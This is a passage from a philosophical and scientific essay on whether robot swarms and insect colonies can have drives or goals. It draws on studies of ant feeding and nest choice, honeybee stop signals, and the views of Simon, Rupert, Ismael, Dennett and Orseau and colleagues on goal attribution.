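Workers' own empty crops drive them to forage for sugar. Protein raises a harder problem, because the ants that collect it are not the ones that need it most. *Effects of macro- and micro-nutrients on momentary and season-long feeding responses* explains that carbohydrate fuels the workers, while queens need protein to produce eggs and the brood needs it to grow. Large amounts of protein are toxic to workers. In experiments described in *Observations of the “Egg White Injury” in Ants*, workers lived an average of about 243 days on a mixed-protein diet with one part protein to five parts carbohydrate, but only about 23 days when the proportions were reversed.

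*The communal stomach of an ant colony* (2009), a press release from a French laboratory, describes Audrey Dussutour and Stephen Simpson's study of this problem in whole colonies. Colonies reared on protein-rich food lost up to 75% of their ants, while those reared on food with less protein lost under 5%. Mortality was lower in colonies with larvae, because the workers left some of the processing to the larvae, which digest protein better. The amount of protein a colony can safely eat therefore depends on its mix of members, and feeding tests on isolated workers would measure it incorrectly.

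That mix also affects what colonies collect. When researchers added brood to colonies of *Rhytidoponera* ants, the workers brought in more food and more protein. A forager in such a colony is responding to a need that her own body does not have. CRCA's *collective intelligence in the face of nutritional challenges in ants*, which presents a later study by Dussutour's group, also reports that foragers compensate for the colony's nutritional deficiencies. But protein collected and deaths are measured across the colony, and neither measurement shows how a forager detects a shortage among the larvae. Csata and Dussutour say that regulation requires an organism to judge food quality, compare its present nutritional state with the desired one, and combine the two assessments. In a colony, different ants may do different parts of this.

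Not every colony balances its diet in the same way. *Using nutritional geometry to define the fundamental macronutrient niche* describes pharaoh ant colonies that were given no choice of food. Over 12 days, they harvested about the same total whatever the food contained, so their protein intake rose and fell with the food's protein content. More workers survived in colonies that could choose between foods. Colonies seem to regulate the total they harvest when they have no choice, and to have some ability to correct the mixture when they do.

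Fire ants show why a change in response is weak evidence of a drive. According to *Seasonality Directs Contrasting Food Collection Behavior and Nutrient Regulation Strategies in Ants*, colonies regulated their nutrients very differently in summer and autumn, even though the researchers kept temperature, day length and food supply the same and used colonies of similar composition. They concluded that the difference was pre-programmed. Something inside the colonies had changed, which is enough for motivation in the widest sense, but the change did not correspond to any known shortage. The experiments with added brood are better evidence of a drive because they changed what the colonies needed.

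### Consistent colonies, inconsistent ants

Colonies also have to choose where to live. *Temnothorax* ants are so small that a whole colony can fit inside a nutshell. If their nest is ruined, scouts look for a new one, and when enough of them gather at the same site, they start carrying their nestmates there. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes an experiment in which Stephen Pratt and Susan Edwards gave 26 colonies a choice between two artificial nests. Nest A had a dark interior, which ants like, but a large entrance, which is harder to defend. Nest B had a small entrance but a bright interior. The colonies split about equally between them.

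The researchers then added a decoy, for example a nest like B with an even brighter interior. Because the decoy is worse than B, it gives an ant no reason to change its preference between A and B. Humans and other animals often shift towards the option that looks good next to the decoy, but the colonies did not.

Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, compared intact colonies with isolated ants. The isolated ants switched their preference between the two good nests after encountering a decoy, while colonies given the same choice kept theirs. The colony's choice is therefore not just a typical ant's choice repeated many times, since a typical ant that has seen all the options makes a mistake the colony avoids.

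The likely explanation is that most scouts in a colony visit only one site, so they have nothing to compare it with. *Collective versus individual cognition in decision-making by ant colonies* reports that a single worker can make the whole decision if she has timely access to every option, but that fully informed workers are more prone to certain systematic errors. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* (Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik, 2018) reports that lone ants also choose less well when there are many options, and that this affects colonies less.

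A response threshold can replace comparison. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) models scouts that recruit nestmates to any site above a certain quality and otherwise keep searching. *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality* (Yamamoto and Hasegawa, 2017) argues that variation in thresholds among members helps. Suppose that ten ants have thresholds from 1 to 10. Six ants accept a site of quality 6 and eight accept a site of quality 8, so the better site wins a majority vote even though no ant has ranked the two. In the 2017 paper's experiment, colonies of *Myrmica kotokui* preferred the better of two options, and the workers' thresholds varied as this explanation requires.

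Groups don't always make good decisions. When recruits attract more recruits, the strength of this feedback determines how often the best option wins. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, show in a model that the ideal strength depends on the number of options, so adding an option can shift a group's preference and make the group look irrational. *Flexibility of collective decision making during house hunting in Temnothorax ants* points out that feedback can also lock a colony into a site that has become the worse one. Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, found that colonies had no advantage over individual ants when the task was easy.

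The decoy experiments changed the options and looked for a stable preference, so they provide little evidence about whether a colony's response changes with its state. Sasaki and Pratt addressed this in a separate experiment, first letting 54 colonies choose between nests with small entrances and nests with dark interiors. Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds* reports that they then gave 26 of the colonies choices between different entrance sizes and the other 28 choices between different light levels. Afterward, the two groups' preferences in the original choice differed, which ASU News' *ASU scientists discover that ants, like humans, can change their priorities* likens to a change of priorities in humans. The colonies' response to the same nests had changed because of experience rather than a deficit. The experiment measured only what the colonies chose, so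 the change could be stored in the memories of individual scouts.

### Stop signals in a bee swarm

Researchers have recorded some of the signals that honeybees exchange while a swarm chooses a new home. A swarm consists of a queen and several thousand workers that have left their hive. Several hundred scouts search for sites and advertise them with waggle dances, which show other bees where to go. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, studied how scouts also stop one another's dances. A scout butts a dancer with her head and gives a vibration that lasts about a fifth of a second. One signal rarely ends a dance, but several together make the dancer more likely to stop.

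The team set up two swarms, one at a time, on an island with no natural nest sites and gave each a choice of two identical boxes. They marked visitors to one box with pink paint and visitors to the other with yellow. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and only 24 from scouts of their own. Once enough scouts had backed one site and the swarm was preparing to leave, dancers received 185 from the other colour and 210 from their own, about what one would expect if scouts ignored colour.

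Scouts' response to the same dance therefore depends on the state of the swarm. They send few stop signals to dancers for their own site before the decision and many after it. Two more swarms, given only one box, supported this interpretation. Before the decision, 26% of their dancers received stop signals, compared with 66% in the swarms with two boxes. After the decision, most dancers received them in both conditions.

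Stop signals aimed at the other side can break a tie. Suppose that 30 pink and 20 yellow bees are dancing, and each receives stop signals only from the opposite side. If every dancer gives one signal a minute, a yellow dancer receives 1.5 a minute and a pink dancer about 0.7, so yellow loses support faster and the gap widens. If the bees instead spread the same 50 signals evenly over all the dancers, each dancer receives one a minute, and the signals don't widen the gap.

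Seeley and colleagues found the same difference in a mathematical model of the swarm. With indiscriminate signals, the scouts stayed permanently divided between two equal sites. With targeted signals above a critical rate, the swarm settled on one of the equal sites at random, or on the better site when the difference in quality was large enough. The team measured the signals in real bees, but the claim that they prevent deadlock comes from the model, since the team did not test whether a real swarm deadlocks when the signals are blocked.

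When a honeybee swarm chooses a home, an internal state coordinates the group, although it is hard to identify that state as a drive. A homeless swarm lacks something it needs, and some theorists treat a honeybee colony as a self-regulating organisation for reasons that go beyond nest choice. But the team observed a switch between deciding and leaving, which tracked how far the decision had progressed rather than how badly the swarm needed shelter. A more direct test for a drive would compare swarms that had been exposed for different lengths of time, or to worse weather.

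### Members with motives of their own

Unlike the robots in a swarm, each ant or bee may have motivation of its own. In the *Camponotus* colonies, recipients stopped short of filling their crops, so physical capacity alone did not determine the size of an exchange. Greenwald and colleagues suspect that the ants sense tension in the crop wall. *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* lists a bee's motivational state among the internal factors that affect how she responds to information. A colony with a drive could therefore consist of members with drives, so it would not show that a group can acquire motivation from parts that have none.

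The fact that a colony's members have motives is not enough reason to credit the colony with one. Fifty hungry ants in separate boxes, for example, would not make a hungry colony. The ants in the sugar experiments are different because one ant's empty crop changes how soon another goes out for food.

Mathematically, that link requires only two simple things of the ants. Recipients have to accept, on average, a fixed share of the room they have left, and carriers have to leave at a rate that depends on how fast their own load shrinks. An engineer could build small mobile tanks with valves that meet both conditions. If the engineer divided the tanks with a wall and later removed it, they would slow down and speed up again as the ants did, so we can't tell from that experiment whether a colony's hunger depends on its members being able to want anything.

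## The view that a swarm is only a mechanism

Sceptics about group motivation argue that if local rules are enough to produce everything a robot swarm or insect colony does, a motive belonging to the group explains nothing further, so there is no reason to believe in one. Similarly, few people would call a set of tanks and valves hungry, even if it fetched sugar water just as the ants do.

### The argument from sufficiency

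This argument is at its most persuasive for robots that can do almost nothing. Steinberg and Solovey (2025), in *Impossibility of Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, analyse a design that Gauci and colleagues published in 2014. Each robot has two wheels and a sensor that detects only whether another robot is straight ahead. It has no memory, sends no messages and computes nothing. Four wheel speeds make up the whole controller, with negative numbers for reverse:

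nothing ahead: left wheel −0.7, right wheel −1

robot ahead: left wheel 1, right wheel −1

A robot moves backward in a circle when it sees nothing and spins in place when it sees another robot. Groups of these robots usually form a cluster, both in simulation and with physical robots, and someone watching might think they were trying to find each other.

The four numbers also explain when the robots fail to gather. If two robots start back to back, each pushes backward against the other and neither moves, so a group of such pairs never gathers. Steinberg and Solovey prove that every controller of this type fails from some starting arrangement. They sort the possible controllers into 36 categories by how a robot moves with and without another in view, and find an arrangement that defeats each category. The proof assumes perfect sensors and wheels that never slip, and a little noise can free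 stuck robots. Still, we can predict both the clusters and the deadlocks from the wheel speeds, but only the clusters from the idea that the robots want to be together.

Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues made a similar case for insects in a 1997 review. Some termites build pillars from soil pellets that carry a scent. At first the workers drop pellets at random. Once a deposit is large enough, its scent attracts workers who add more pellets, and a pillar grows. In a small group the scent fades between visits, so no pillar forms. A larger group following the same rule is enough to produce the change from scattered pellets to pillars, even though the change looks like a decision to start building. Bonabeau and colleagues conclude that in such cases there is "no need to invoke individual complexity".

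That conclusion is about the individual insects. To extend it to the group, a sceptic needs a principle like the one the philosopher Rupert defends in *Against Group Cognitive States*: if a group has mental states, those states must help to explain what happens. People may say that Microsoft intends to hire someone, but the hiring committee's votes and the work of the person who sends the letter completely explain the hiring, so an additional intention of Microsoft's would explain nothing more.

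Rupert applies the principle to animals as well. When 80% of the food is at one site and 20% at another, roughly 80% of the animals often go to the first site, as if the population had worked out how to use the food efficiently. But a single great tit already divides its visits between sites in proportion to the food it has found at each, so the distribution of a hundred great tits follows from adding up their individual visits.

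However, a simulation can reproduce a behaviour without explaining it. When simple rules produce pillars in a simulation, this shows that the rules could be enough, but it takes further experiments to show that termites follow them. The same is true of the rule that might govern the sugar-fed ants' trips. Robots are the exception, because an engineer can read their rules in the program.

### Simon's ant

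The computer scientist Herbert Simon made the best-known argument against reading too much into an insect's behaviour in *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial*. He describes an ant crossing a beach on its way home. It climbs a steep slope at an angle, goes around a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Drawn on paper, its path is so irregular that it could belong to a skier on a rocky slope or a student searching for a proof in geometry. But the ant deals with each obstacle only when it reaches it, so the complexity of the path comes from the surface of the beach. Another small creature heading for the same home might well take a similar path.

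Simon's hypothesis is that the ant is simple as a behaving system, however complicated its cells are. He thought an engineer could test this by building an ant-sized machine with a few rules for slopes and obstacles. Grey Walter had already built a similar machine, a "turtle" that explored a surface and returned to its nest to recharge.

The idea also applies to whole colonies. *Complexity of Environment and Parsimony of Decision Rules in Insect Societies* (Detrain and Deneubourg, 2002) describes ant colonies that forage differently in different surroundings, although the ants always recruit one another by the same rules. Bonabeau and colleagues cite simulations and field experiments suggesting that differences in raiding patterns between army ant species could result from how their prey is distributed. An observer who saw one colony send out a dense column and another a wide fan might credit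 them with different strategies when only the distribution of their prey differed.

This is a good reason not to infer a complicated mind from a complicated path, but a much weaker reason to deny a motive, because Simon's ant still has a goal. It has "a general sense of where home lies", and without that sense it would take a different path across the same beach. A hungry Jasmine robot would also take a complicated route through a crowded arena, and the crowd would explain its turns but not why it had left its work.

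Simon makes the same claim about human beings, at least as thinkers. To make it plausible, he counts a person's memory as part of the environment to which the person adapts. This helps his case a good deal, because most of what distinguishes one person's thinking from another's then lies outside the thinker. Weizenbaum (1975) objected that the ant hypothesis deliberately distorts reality and that science then accepts the distortion as a complete account.

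### The same argument applied to brains

If a swarm has no motive because its simple parts and their surroundings explain its behavior, it is hard to see why a person would have one. Neurons also follow local rules, and a complete account of them would in principle explain everything a hungry person does. Rupert attributes this objection to the cognitive scientists Goldstone and Gureckis and gives two replies.

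His first reply is that people have independent evidence of their own mental states. They are often wrong about which motive led them to act, but this gives them little reason to doubt that they have motives. Nobody has such evidence about a swarm, though it's unclear how much that proves, since nobody has it about a blowfly either.

He puts more weight on the difference between removing duplicates within one kind of explanation and eliminating that kind of explanation. Once psychologists have explained a hiring by the employees' intentions, adding an intention of the company duplicates the explanation. Neurons do not duplicate intentions in this way, because psychology describes patterns that very different physical systems can share, and neuroscience has no natural way to express those patterns.

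Rupert is writing about groups of thinkers. Applied to swarms, his principle counts more heavily against ant colonies than against groups of tanks, although most people would have expected the reverse. Ants plausibly have drives of their own, so a colony's hunger looks like a duplicate of theirs, whereas the hunger of a group of tanks would duplicate nothing because tanks have no drives. To deny that the tanks as a group are hungry, one would have to argue directly from valves to the absence of hunger, much as Rupert's opponents argue from neurons to the absence of thoughts.

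Unlike the great tits' behaviour, even the ant colony's is not the sum of what each member would do alone. A *Camponotus* forager slows down because her nestmates are full. Rupert can fairly reply that his explanations include communication between individuals, as they did at Microsoft. But a pattern that depends on how the members interact, and that tanks could share with ants, begins to resemble the patterns he uses to defend psychology.

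A more basic problem with the argument from sufficiency is that it treats a motive as something that would have to exist in addition to the rules. A blowfly's gut nerve and taste receptors may completely explain its feeding, yet biologists who trace the nerve think they are finding out how the fly's hunger works. If a drive is a certain arrangement of parts, describing the parts can't show that there is no drive. A sceptic needs to say what kind of arrangement amounts to having a goal and why swarms don't have it.

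### The ship and its map

Ismael (2010), in *Self-Organization and Self-Governance*, draws a principled line between systems that literally have goals and systems we only describe as if they did. She places people in the first group and insect colonies in the second. She rejects Daniel Dennett's claim that no such line exists, and she does not think that talk of goals is always a convenient fiction.

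Her main example is a ship. Each member of the crew follows a simple script, such as reading one instrument or passing on one number, and nobody on board, including the captain, has a plan of the whole. The crew's readings fix the ship's position on a map. The officers compare that position with the destination, choose a direction, and give commands that set the sails and rudder. As the ship moves, the crew takes new readings and updates the position on the map.

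Ismael calls this process a self-representational loop. It gathers information from across a system into one model of the system in its surroundings, and the system steers by that model. The process is a loop because the ship's movements affect its next readings. Ismael thinks the human mind and body are related in much the same way. Information from the senses goes into a model of the body in its environment, and this model guides the limbs, though not the heartbeat or the immune system.

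In a self-organising system, by contrast, information about the whole reaches the parts without passing through any such model. When food is scarce, the separate cells of a slime mould release a chemical called cAMP. Cells that detect it release more, and a pattern of high and low concentrations builds up. Each cell moves towards the highest concentration until the cells meet and form a stalk and cap. The chemical guides each cell by carrying information about where the others are, but nothing combines that information into a plan.

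Ismael admits that one could call a chemical field like this a distributed self-model, but she distinguishes it from the ship's map in two ways. The map separates what the world is like from where the ship is in it, so the same map remains useful wherever the ship goes. The map also lets the crew combine new readings with stored information.

This matters for the response function, her term for the mapping from each stimulus to a response. The slime mould's response function is fixed, so the same concentrations around a cell always make it move the same way. The ship's is flexible. If the crew sights a lighthouse to the left, the ship may turn left when entering the harbour and right when leaving it, because the map shows a different position and destination each time.

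Not every change in a response function counts as flexibility. Responses also change when parts wear out or when an innate programme unfolds, as in the fire ants' seasonal feeding, but these changes don't adjust the system to its circumstances. Conditioning does, but only after repeated exposure. A robot that needs 20 trials to learn which way to turn for its charger will never learn the current direction if someone moves the charger every five trials. A robot with a map has to correct only one entry and can then turn the right way on the next trial.

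Ismael calls systems that change only through conditioning "adaptive" and places them below her line. Conditioning works well when the world changes slowly relative to the speed of learning. A moving animal's location changes too fast for that, so an animal whose responses have to depend on where it is needs to represent its location explicitly. If speed were the only difference, it would be a matter of degree, and learners would look more flexible the faster they learned. The map makes the difference one of kind because it lets a system respond correctly to a combination of place and goal it has never met.

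Missiles that navigate by GPS, armies under central command and centrally planned economies fall above the line, while termite colonies, schools of fish and free markets fall below it. Ismael says that such self-organising systems lack goals of their own and cannot carry out complex plans over time. They are also hard to direct, because they have no central authority to take orders, whereas a legislature that wants bullets off the shelves of every Walmart can give the order to head office.

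### Testing the line on colonies

A colony doesn't fall below Ismael's line just because it has no central place. She allows the map to be "virtual and distributed", and it doesn't need a subsystem devoted to it. So a collective could in principle have a map even if no member held more than a fragment of it, just as nobody on the ship has the whole plan. To rule this out, one would have to show that nothing in the colony combines the fragments and steers by the result.

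*Improving Decision Speed, Accuracy and Group Cohesion through Early Information Gathering* reports experiments on house-hunting ants. They indicate that exploring ants collect information about possible nest sites while the old nest is still intact, and that scouts later retrieve and share it during a move, which affects how the whole colony performs. This conflicts with Ismael's claim that stored information does not affect how a stimulus leads to behaviour in self-organising systems. The information might be in the memories of informed ants, in chemical marks or in both. So colonies do use stored information, but a few well-informed scouts and some scent marks could account for this without any shared map.

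Ismael offers a more general sign of self-governance, which is that a system's responses vary in more ways than the stimulus does. But she concedes in a footnote that such variation is not enough to show self-governance. A robot that turns left or right at random behaves more variably than its surroundings do, but it does not govern itself. There is also no neutral way to measure how complex a stimulus is, because one first has to decide what counts as part of it.

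What one counts as the stimulus also affects how one reads the wall experiment, in which foragers sped up again once they could reach their hungry nestmates. If the stimulus is the sugar alone, the colony's response function changed, and neither ageing nor slow conditioning explains why. But the function stayed fixed if the stimulus includes the hungry nestmates' crops. Ismael would presumably prefer this second description, but the ship's responses would also look fixed if one counted the marks on its map as part of the stimulus.

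She could answer that she defines flexibility as adjustment to external circumstances, and that the colony's food supply is an internal one. That would keep the colony below the line, but it would also mean that hunger by itself is never flexibility in her sense, even in a dog. Her line is therefore a poor guide to which systems have drives, since a system can have a drive without having a map.

Ismael's claim that colonies in the same external conditions behave "(more or less)" alike is easier to check, and the evidence does not support it well. Desert harvester ants lose water while they forage. A forager is more likely to go out when she meets many ants returning with food, and humidity also affects whether she goes. Gordon, Dektar and Pinter-Wollman (2013), in *Harvester Ant Colony Variation in Foraging Activity and Response to Humidity*, changed the rate at which foragers returned in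 94 trials with 17 colonies over three years. Returning foragers had more effect on departures when the air was humid, and some colonies were consistently more active than others.

*Harvester ant colonies differ in collective behavioural plasticity to regulate water loss* reports that about 38% of colonies consistently cut back their foraging on dry days, another 40% did so in some years but not most, and the remaining 22% did not cut back and sometimes foraged more. Some biologists describe these differences as colony "personality". According to *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects*, a colony lives for 20 to 30 years, as long as its queen, and successive generations of workers show the same tendencies.

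A laboratory study of termites suggests that it takes little to produce such differences. In *Emergence of intercolonial variation in termite shelter tube patterns*, Mizumoto, Kobayashi and Matsuura (2015) put workers from five colonies, in groups of 50 or 400, into identical containers, each with a block of sawdust, for 30 days. Some groups built long covered tubes and others spread flat mats over the floor, and the structures differed significantly between colonies.

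Mizumoto and colleagues then reproduced the variety in a simulation by changing two numbers, the share of workers that build and their sensitivity to scent. In the model, leaving aside the direction of building, a worker's chance of building at a site is proportional to the site's basic attractiveness raised to the power of the worker's sensitivity. If one site is twice as attractive as another, a worker with a sensitivity of 1 is twice as likely to build there, and a worker with a sensitivity of 3 is eight times as likely. Highly sensitive workers therefore concentrate on a few places and produce tubes, while less sensitive ones build all around the edge and produce mats.

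Colonies in the same conditions can behave quite differently, but different fixed response functions would be enough to cause this, and chance can cause it too. Bonabeau and colleagues describe ants choosing between two equally long branches of a bridge. A few more ants happen to take one branch, their scent attracts others, and the colony settles on that branch. If researchers offer a long branch first and add a short one later, some species stay on the long branch because its scent is already too strong. A colony with a map of both routes could switch to the short one.

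Recent history is a harder case for Ismael than differences between colonies, because the harvester ants' response to the same dryness changed within days. They reduced their foraging more on a dry day that followed days of intermediate humidity than on one that followed humid days. The ants may store water in their bodies during humid weather, though it is still unclear whether they can store enough. If they do, the change works like hunger, through an internal reserve, and again requires no map.

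### Ants, particles and robots

A sceptic might hope to do without Ismael's line by showing that ants and inanimate matter obey the same law. Yin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Stochastic Mechanism Underlying Collective Behavior*, filmed wood ants of the species *Formica polyctena* on a wooden road that narrowed from 40 millimetres to 20. They treated each ant as a particle with an energy of half its speed squared and found that the energies followed a pattern familiar from physics:

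p(energy) = (1 ÷ average) × e^(−energy ÷ average)

Low energies are common under this formula, and high ones are increasingly rare. About 13.5% of readings are more than twice the average, and about 5% are more than three times the average. One such curve is enough to describe particles, but describing the ants took a mixture of two, one for a slow group and one for a fast group, which Yin and colleagues compare to a liquid and a gas. Fewer ants were in the fast group on the narrow part of the road. The ants' turning rates also followed an exponential curve, with a narrower spread at higher speeds.

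The formula describes the distribution with the greatest entropy for a given average, roughly the most spread-out one, so many processes with little in common except a stable average can produce it. A good fit is therefore weak evidence about what sets the average. Collisions between particles set it in a gas, and Yin and colleagues say that biology sets it for the ants.

The fit also does not depend on the order of events. Shuffling the speeds in an ant's journey would leave the curve unchanged, even though the shuffled journey might never reach the nest. A hungry forager and a well-fed one could have identical curves if they moved at the same mixture of speeds, and only the timing and destination of their trips would distinguish them. A drive is evident in what an animal does about a deficit, so a distribution of speeds is not a suitable test for one.

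The robots add less support than they might seem to, because Yin and colleagues programmed them to draw their speeds from the formula. But they do show how little each member needs. In one experiment, a robot's average energy depended only on the light around it, high in bright areas and low in shadow. The robots did not communicate, yet they pushed an object towards a lamp, and 1,200 simulated robots did the same. Whoever placed the lamp chose the goal, because the direction of travel came from the lamp and the shadow behind the object, much as the turns in the ant's path came from Simon's beach.

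Yin and colleagues write that they do not aim to reduce biology to mechanics, and they contrast swarms with particles, which have no common goal "driven by intrinsic motivation". They assume that ants have such a goal but do not test this, so their results can't show whether the ants or the colony has one.

### The verdict on the three cases

On the mechanist view, the Jasmine swarm has no hunger, because the robots' rules and their positions in the arena are enough to explain the queues and the deaths. The swarm also falls below Ismael's line, because nothing combines the robots' readings into a model of the swarm. A single robot probably falls below it too, since it can search for a dock without any record of where it is. Even without Ismael's line, the mechanist could still deny that the swarm is hungry, because the swarm as a whole also lacks a drive in the engineering sense.

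Each robot in the "minimise surprise" swarm has a predictor, which is a little more like a map. But in the offline version, the predictor's output does not guide the robot's actions. In the online version, the master robot provides a kind of central control, since an engineer could redirect the whole swarm by changing the master's instructions. Still, an average prediction score is not a model of the swarm in its surroundings, and the mechanist would say that the swarm avoids surprise only in the sense that its designers selected for low surprise.

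The mechanist holds that the ants are hungry and the colony is not. The ants' crops guide each forager locally, without an intervening map, somewhat as cAMP does in a slime mould. To deny that the colony is hungry, the mechanist relies on a demanding standard, either Ismael's loop or Rupert's ban on duplicates. Someone who requires only that a drive register a deficit and help to correct it can accept the mechanist's whole account of the ants and still call the colony hungry.

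## The view that goals are whatever predicts behaviour

One view is that a system has a goal if we can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it does, and that there is no further fact about whether the goal is really there. A colony can then count as hungry regardless of how its parts fit together. Supposing that a system has goals works very well for people, fairly well for dogs and hardly at all for stones. Whether it works for a robot swarm or an ant colony has to be tested. The philosopher Daniel Dennett is the view's best-known defender, but it grew out of wartime engineering.

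### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces a short and influential essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), to this work. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* proposed studying any object, living or not, by its inputs and outputs, leaving aside its internal structure.

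"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) calls an object's behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A target-seeking torpedo's behaviour is purposeful in this sense, while a clock's movement is orderly but not directed to any final condition. Negative feedback guides the torpedo, which means that the gap between its position and the target's controls what it does next, so it corrects its own errors. A snake's strike is also purposeful, but it is too fast to be corrected on the way.

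Rosenblueth and colleagues also rank feedback by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba only follows whatever it is reacting to, while a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. A bloodhound on a trail predicts nothing, because scent carries only spatial information. An ant following a scent trail presumably predicts nothing either.

Treating organisms and machines alike produced at least one hypothesis that physiologists could investigate. A machine that overcorrects swings further and further to either side of its target. Patients with damage to the cerebellum make very similar swinging movements when they lift a glass of water. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow therefore suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

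By their definition, a Jasmine robot's approach to a dock is purposeful if the dock's signal steers it on the way. One may also interpret the litter robots' behaviour as directed at a pile of 20 pieces, although nobody gave them that target.

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) argues that the words "may interpret" allow too much, and that even the definition of behaviour is too wide. If behaviour is any change of a thing relative to its surroundings, a rock behaves whenever something moves past it. Taylor also doubts that anyone could identify an inanimate object's goal without tacitly relying on human purposes. A torpedo that hits a ship also makes a loud noise and ends up in pieces on the seabed, but we say it was aiming for the ship because we know what torpedoes are for.

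Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, replied with some exasperation that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper and offered no account of purpose in its place. Taylor then supplied one based on belief and desire. He used both terms broadly, so that a man whose chair collapses believed it would hold him even if he had never thought about the chair. According to Nahas's thesis on purpose in biology, *Organisms as Agents* (2025), Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply also loosened their original classification to admit passive objects such as a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel. This is consistent, since a needle does return to north when disturbed, but it leaves the definition more exposed to Taylor's complaint.

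This view is open to simple counterexamples. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, notes that a marble in a bowl shows the usual behavioural signs of a goal, since it reaches the bottom from many starting points and returns there after a push. Philosophers have tried to exclude the marble by requiring more complexity. One requirement is that the system depend on two independent variables, and Bedau responds with a pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Another is that two independent forces bring the system back, and he responds with a pendulum that has a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Both pendulums meet the added requirements, but neither seems any closer than the marble to wanting something.

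Nahas concludes that a goal has to belong to an agent and that a torpedo's purpose comes from the people who built it. Dennett's side of the debate also looks at systems from the outside, but it asks what interpreting a system as having a goal is good for, rather than whether one *may* interpret it that way.

### What a goal description is good for

The computer scientist John McCarthy argues in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs and wants to a machine, provided one does so conservatively. In principle, simulating a program together with its surroundings would always predict its behaviour. But the program's present state may be hidden even from someone who has the code, the simulation might run a billion times too slowly, and the starting conditions may be unknown. In such cases, "it wants to win" may be the best way available to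 express what one knows.

McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat, to which he ascribes three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. He admits that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, but he includes it because a theory that leaves out trivial cases becomes awkward, as the number system would without zero. The language can still be useful for simple devices. McCarthy approved of a manufacturer's instructions for an electric blanket, which warned that a control left on a cold window sill would "think" the whole room was cold and overheat the bed. The warning helps customers decide where to put the control without explaining its circuit.

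Dennett turned the practice into a theory of what beliefs and desires are. Taking the intentional stance means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. One works out what the system ought to believe, given where it is and what it has been able to sense, then what it ought to want, and then what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. The alternatives are the physical stance, which uses the laws of physics, and the design stance, which assumes that a thing will work as designed. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively from the intentional stance is a believer in the full sense. Ismael drew her line between ships and slime moulds partly to resist this conclusion.

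Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics. They would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to us, so whether the intentional stance is useful depends on who is using it. But he insists that the patterns it picks out exist regardless. When two children pull at a toy, assuming that both want it lets us predict what will happen if an adult offers a second one, across an enormous range of possible muscle movements. The Martians would miss this regularity if they looked only at particles.

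So a goal description is justified when it predicts more than a description of the mechanism does, or predicts as much with less effort. This is a fairly good reason not to attribute a goal to the marble. "It wants to be at the bottom" gives only the end point, while gravity and the shape of the bowl give the whole path in a couple of equations.

Bedau objects to making goals depend on human interest. He says that undiscovered forms of life have goals that interest nobody, and that taking an interest in a marble doesn't give it a goal. Both points seem right, but they count against defining goals by interest rather than by prediction. A goal description of an undiscovered worm would predict its movements whether or not anyone ever used it. How hard the alternative descriptions are to use still depends on the observer, and a definite verdict requires specifying both the observer and the alternatives.

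### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn the comparison into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They define a device as a rule that maps what a system has sensed and done to what it does next, and an agent as a goal together with a policy of mostly taking the best available step towards it. They start with three of Dennett's examples. A falling stone is a device, since "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is on the borderline, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short. For the third example, a game-playing computer, they use the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo. The network only reacts to the board, but describing it as a device means listing a vast number of weights, while describing it as an agent takes six words, "it wants to win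 at Go".

An observer collects many possible device rules and many possible goals and gives each a weight before looking at any behaviour. For every rule or goal, one can calculate the probability of the moves that the system then makes, given what it sensed. M(device) is the weighted average of these probabilities over all the rules, and M(agent) is the weighted average over all the goals. If the observer starts with no preference between the two kinds, Bayes' rule gives:

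P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) ÷ (M(agent) + M(device))

If the agent models gave the observed moves a probability of 0.03 on average and the device models gave them 0.01, the system would be an agent with probability 0.75.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device rules could use only the triangle's last move and the contents of the cell in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ rules. The agents had four possible goals, one for each balloon, and made mistakes at an unknown rate. The scores below measure how badly each kind of model predicted the moves, and each point of difference multiplies the odds in favour of the lower-scoring kind by about 2.7.

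| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

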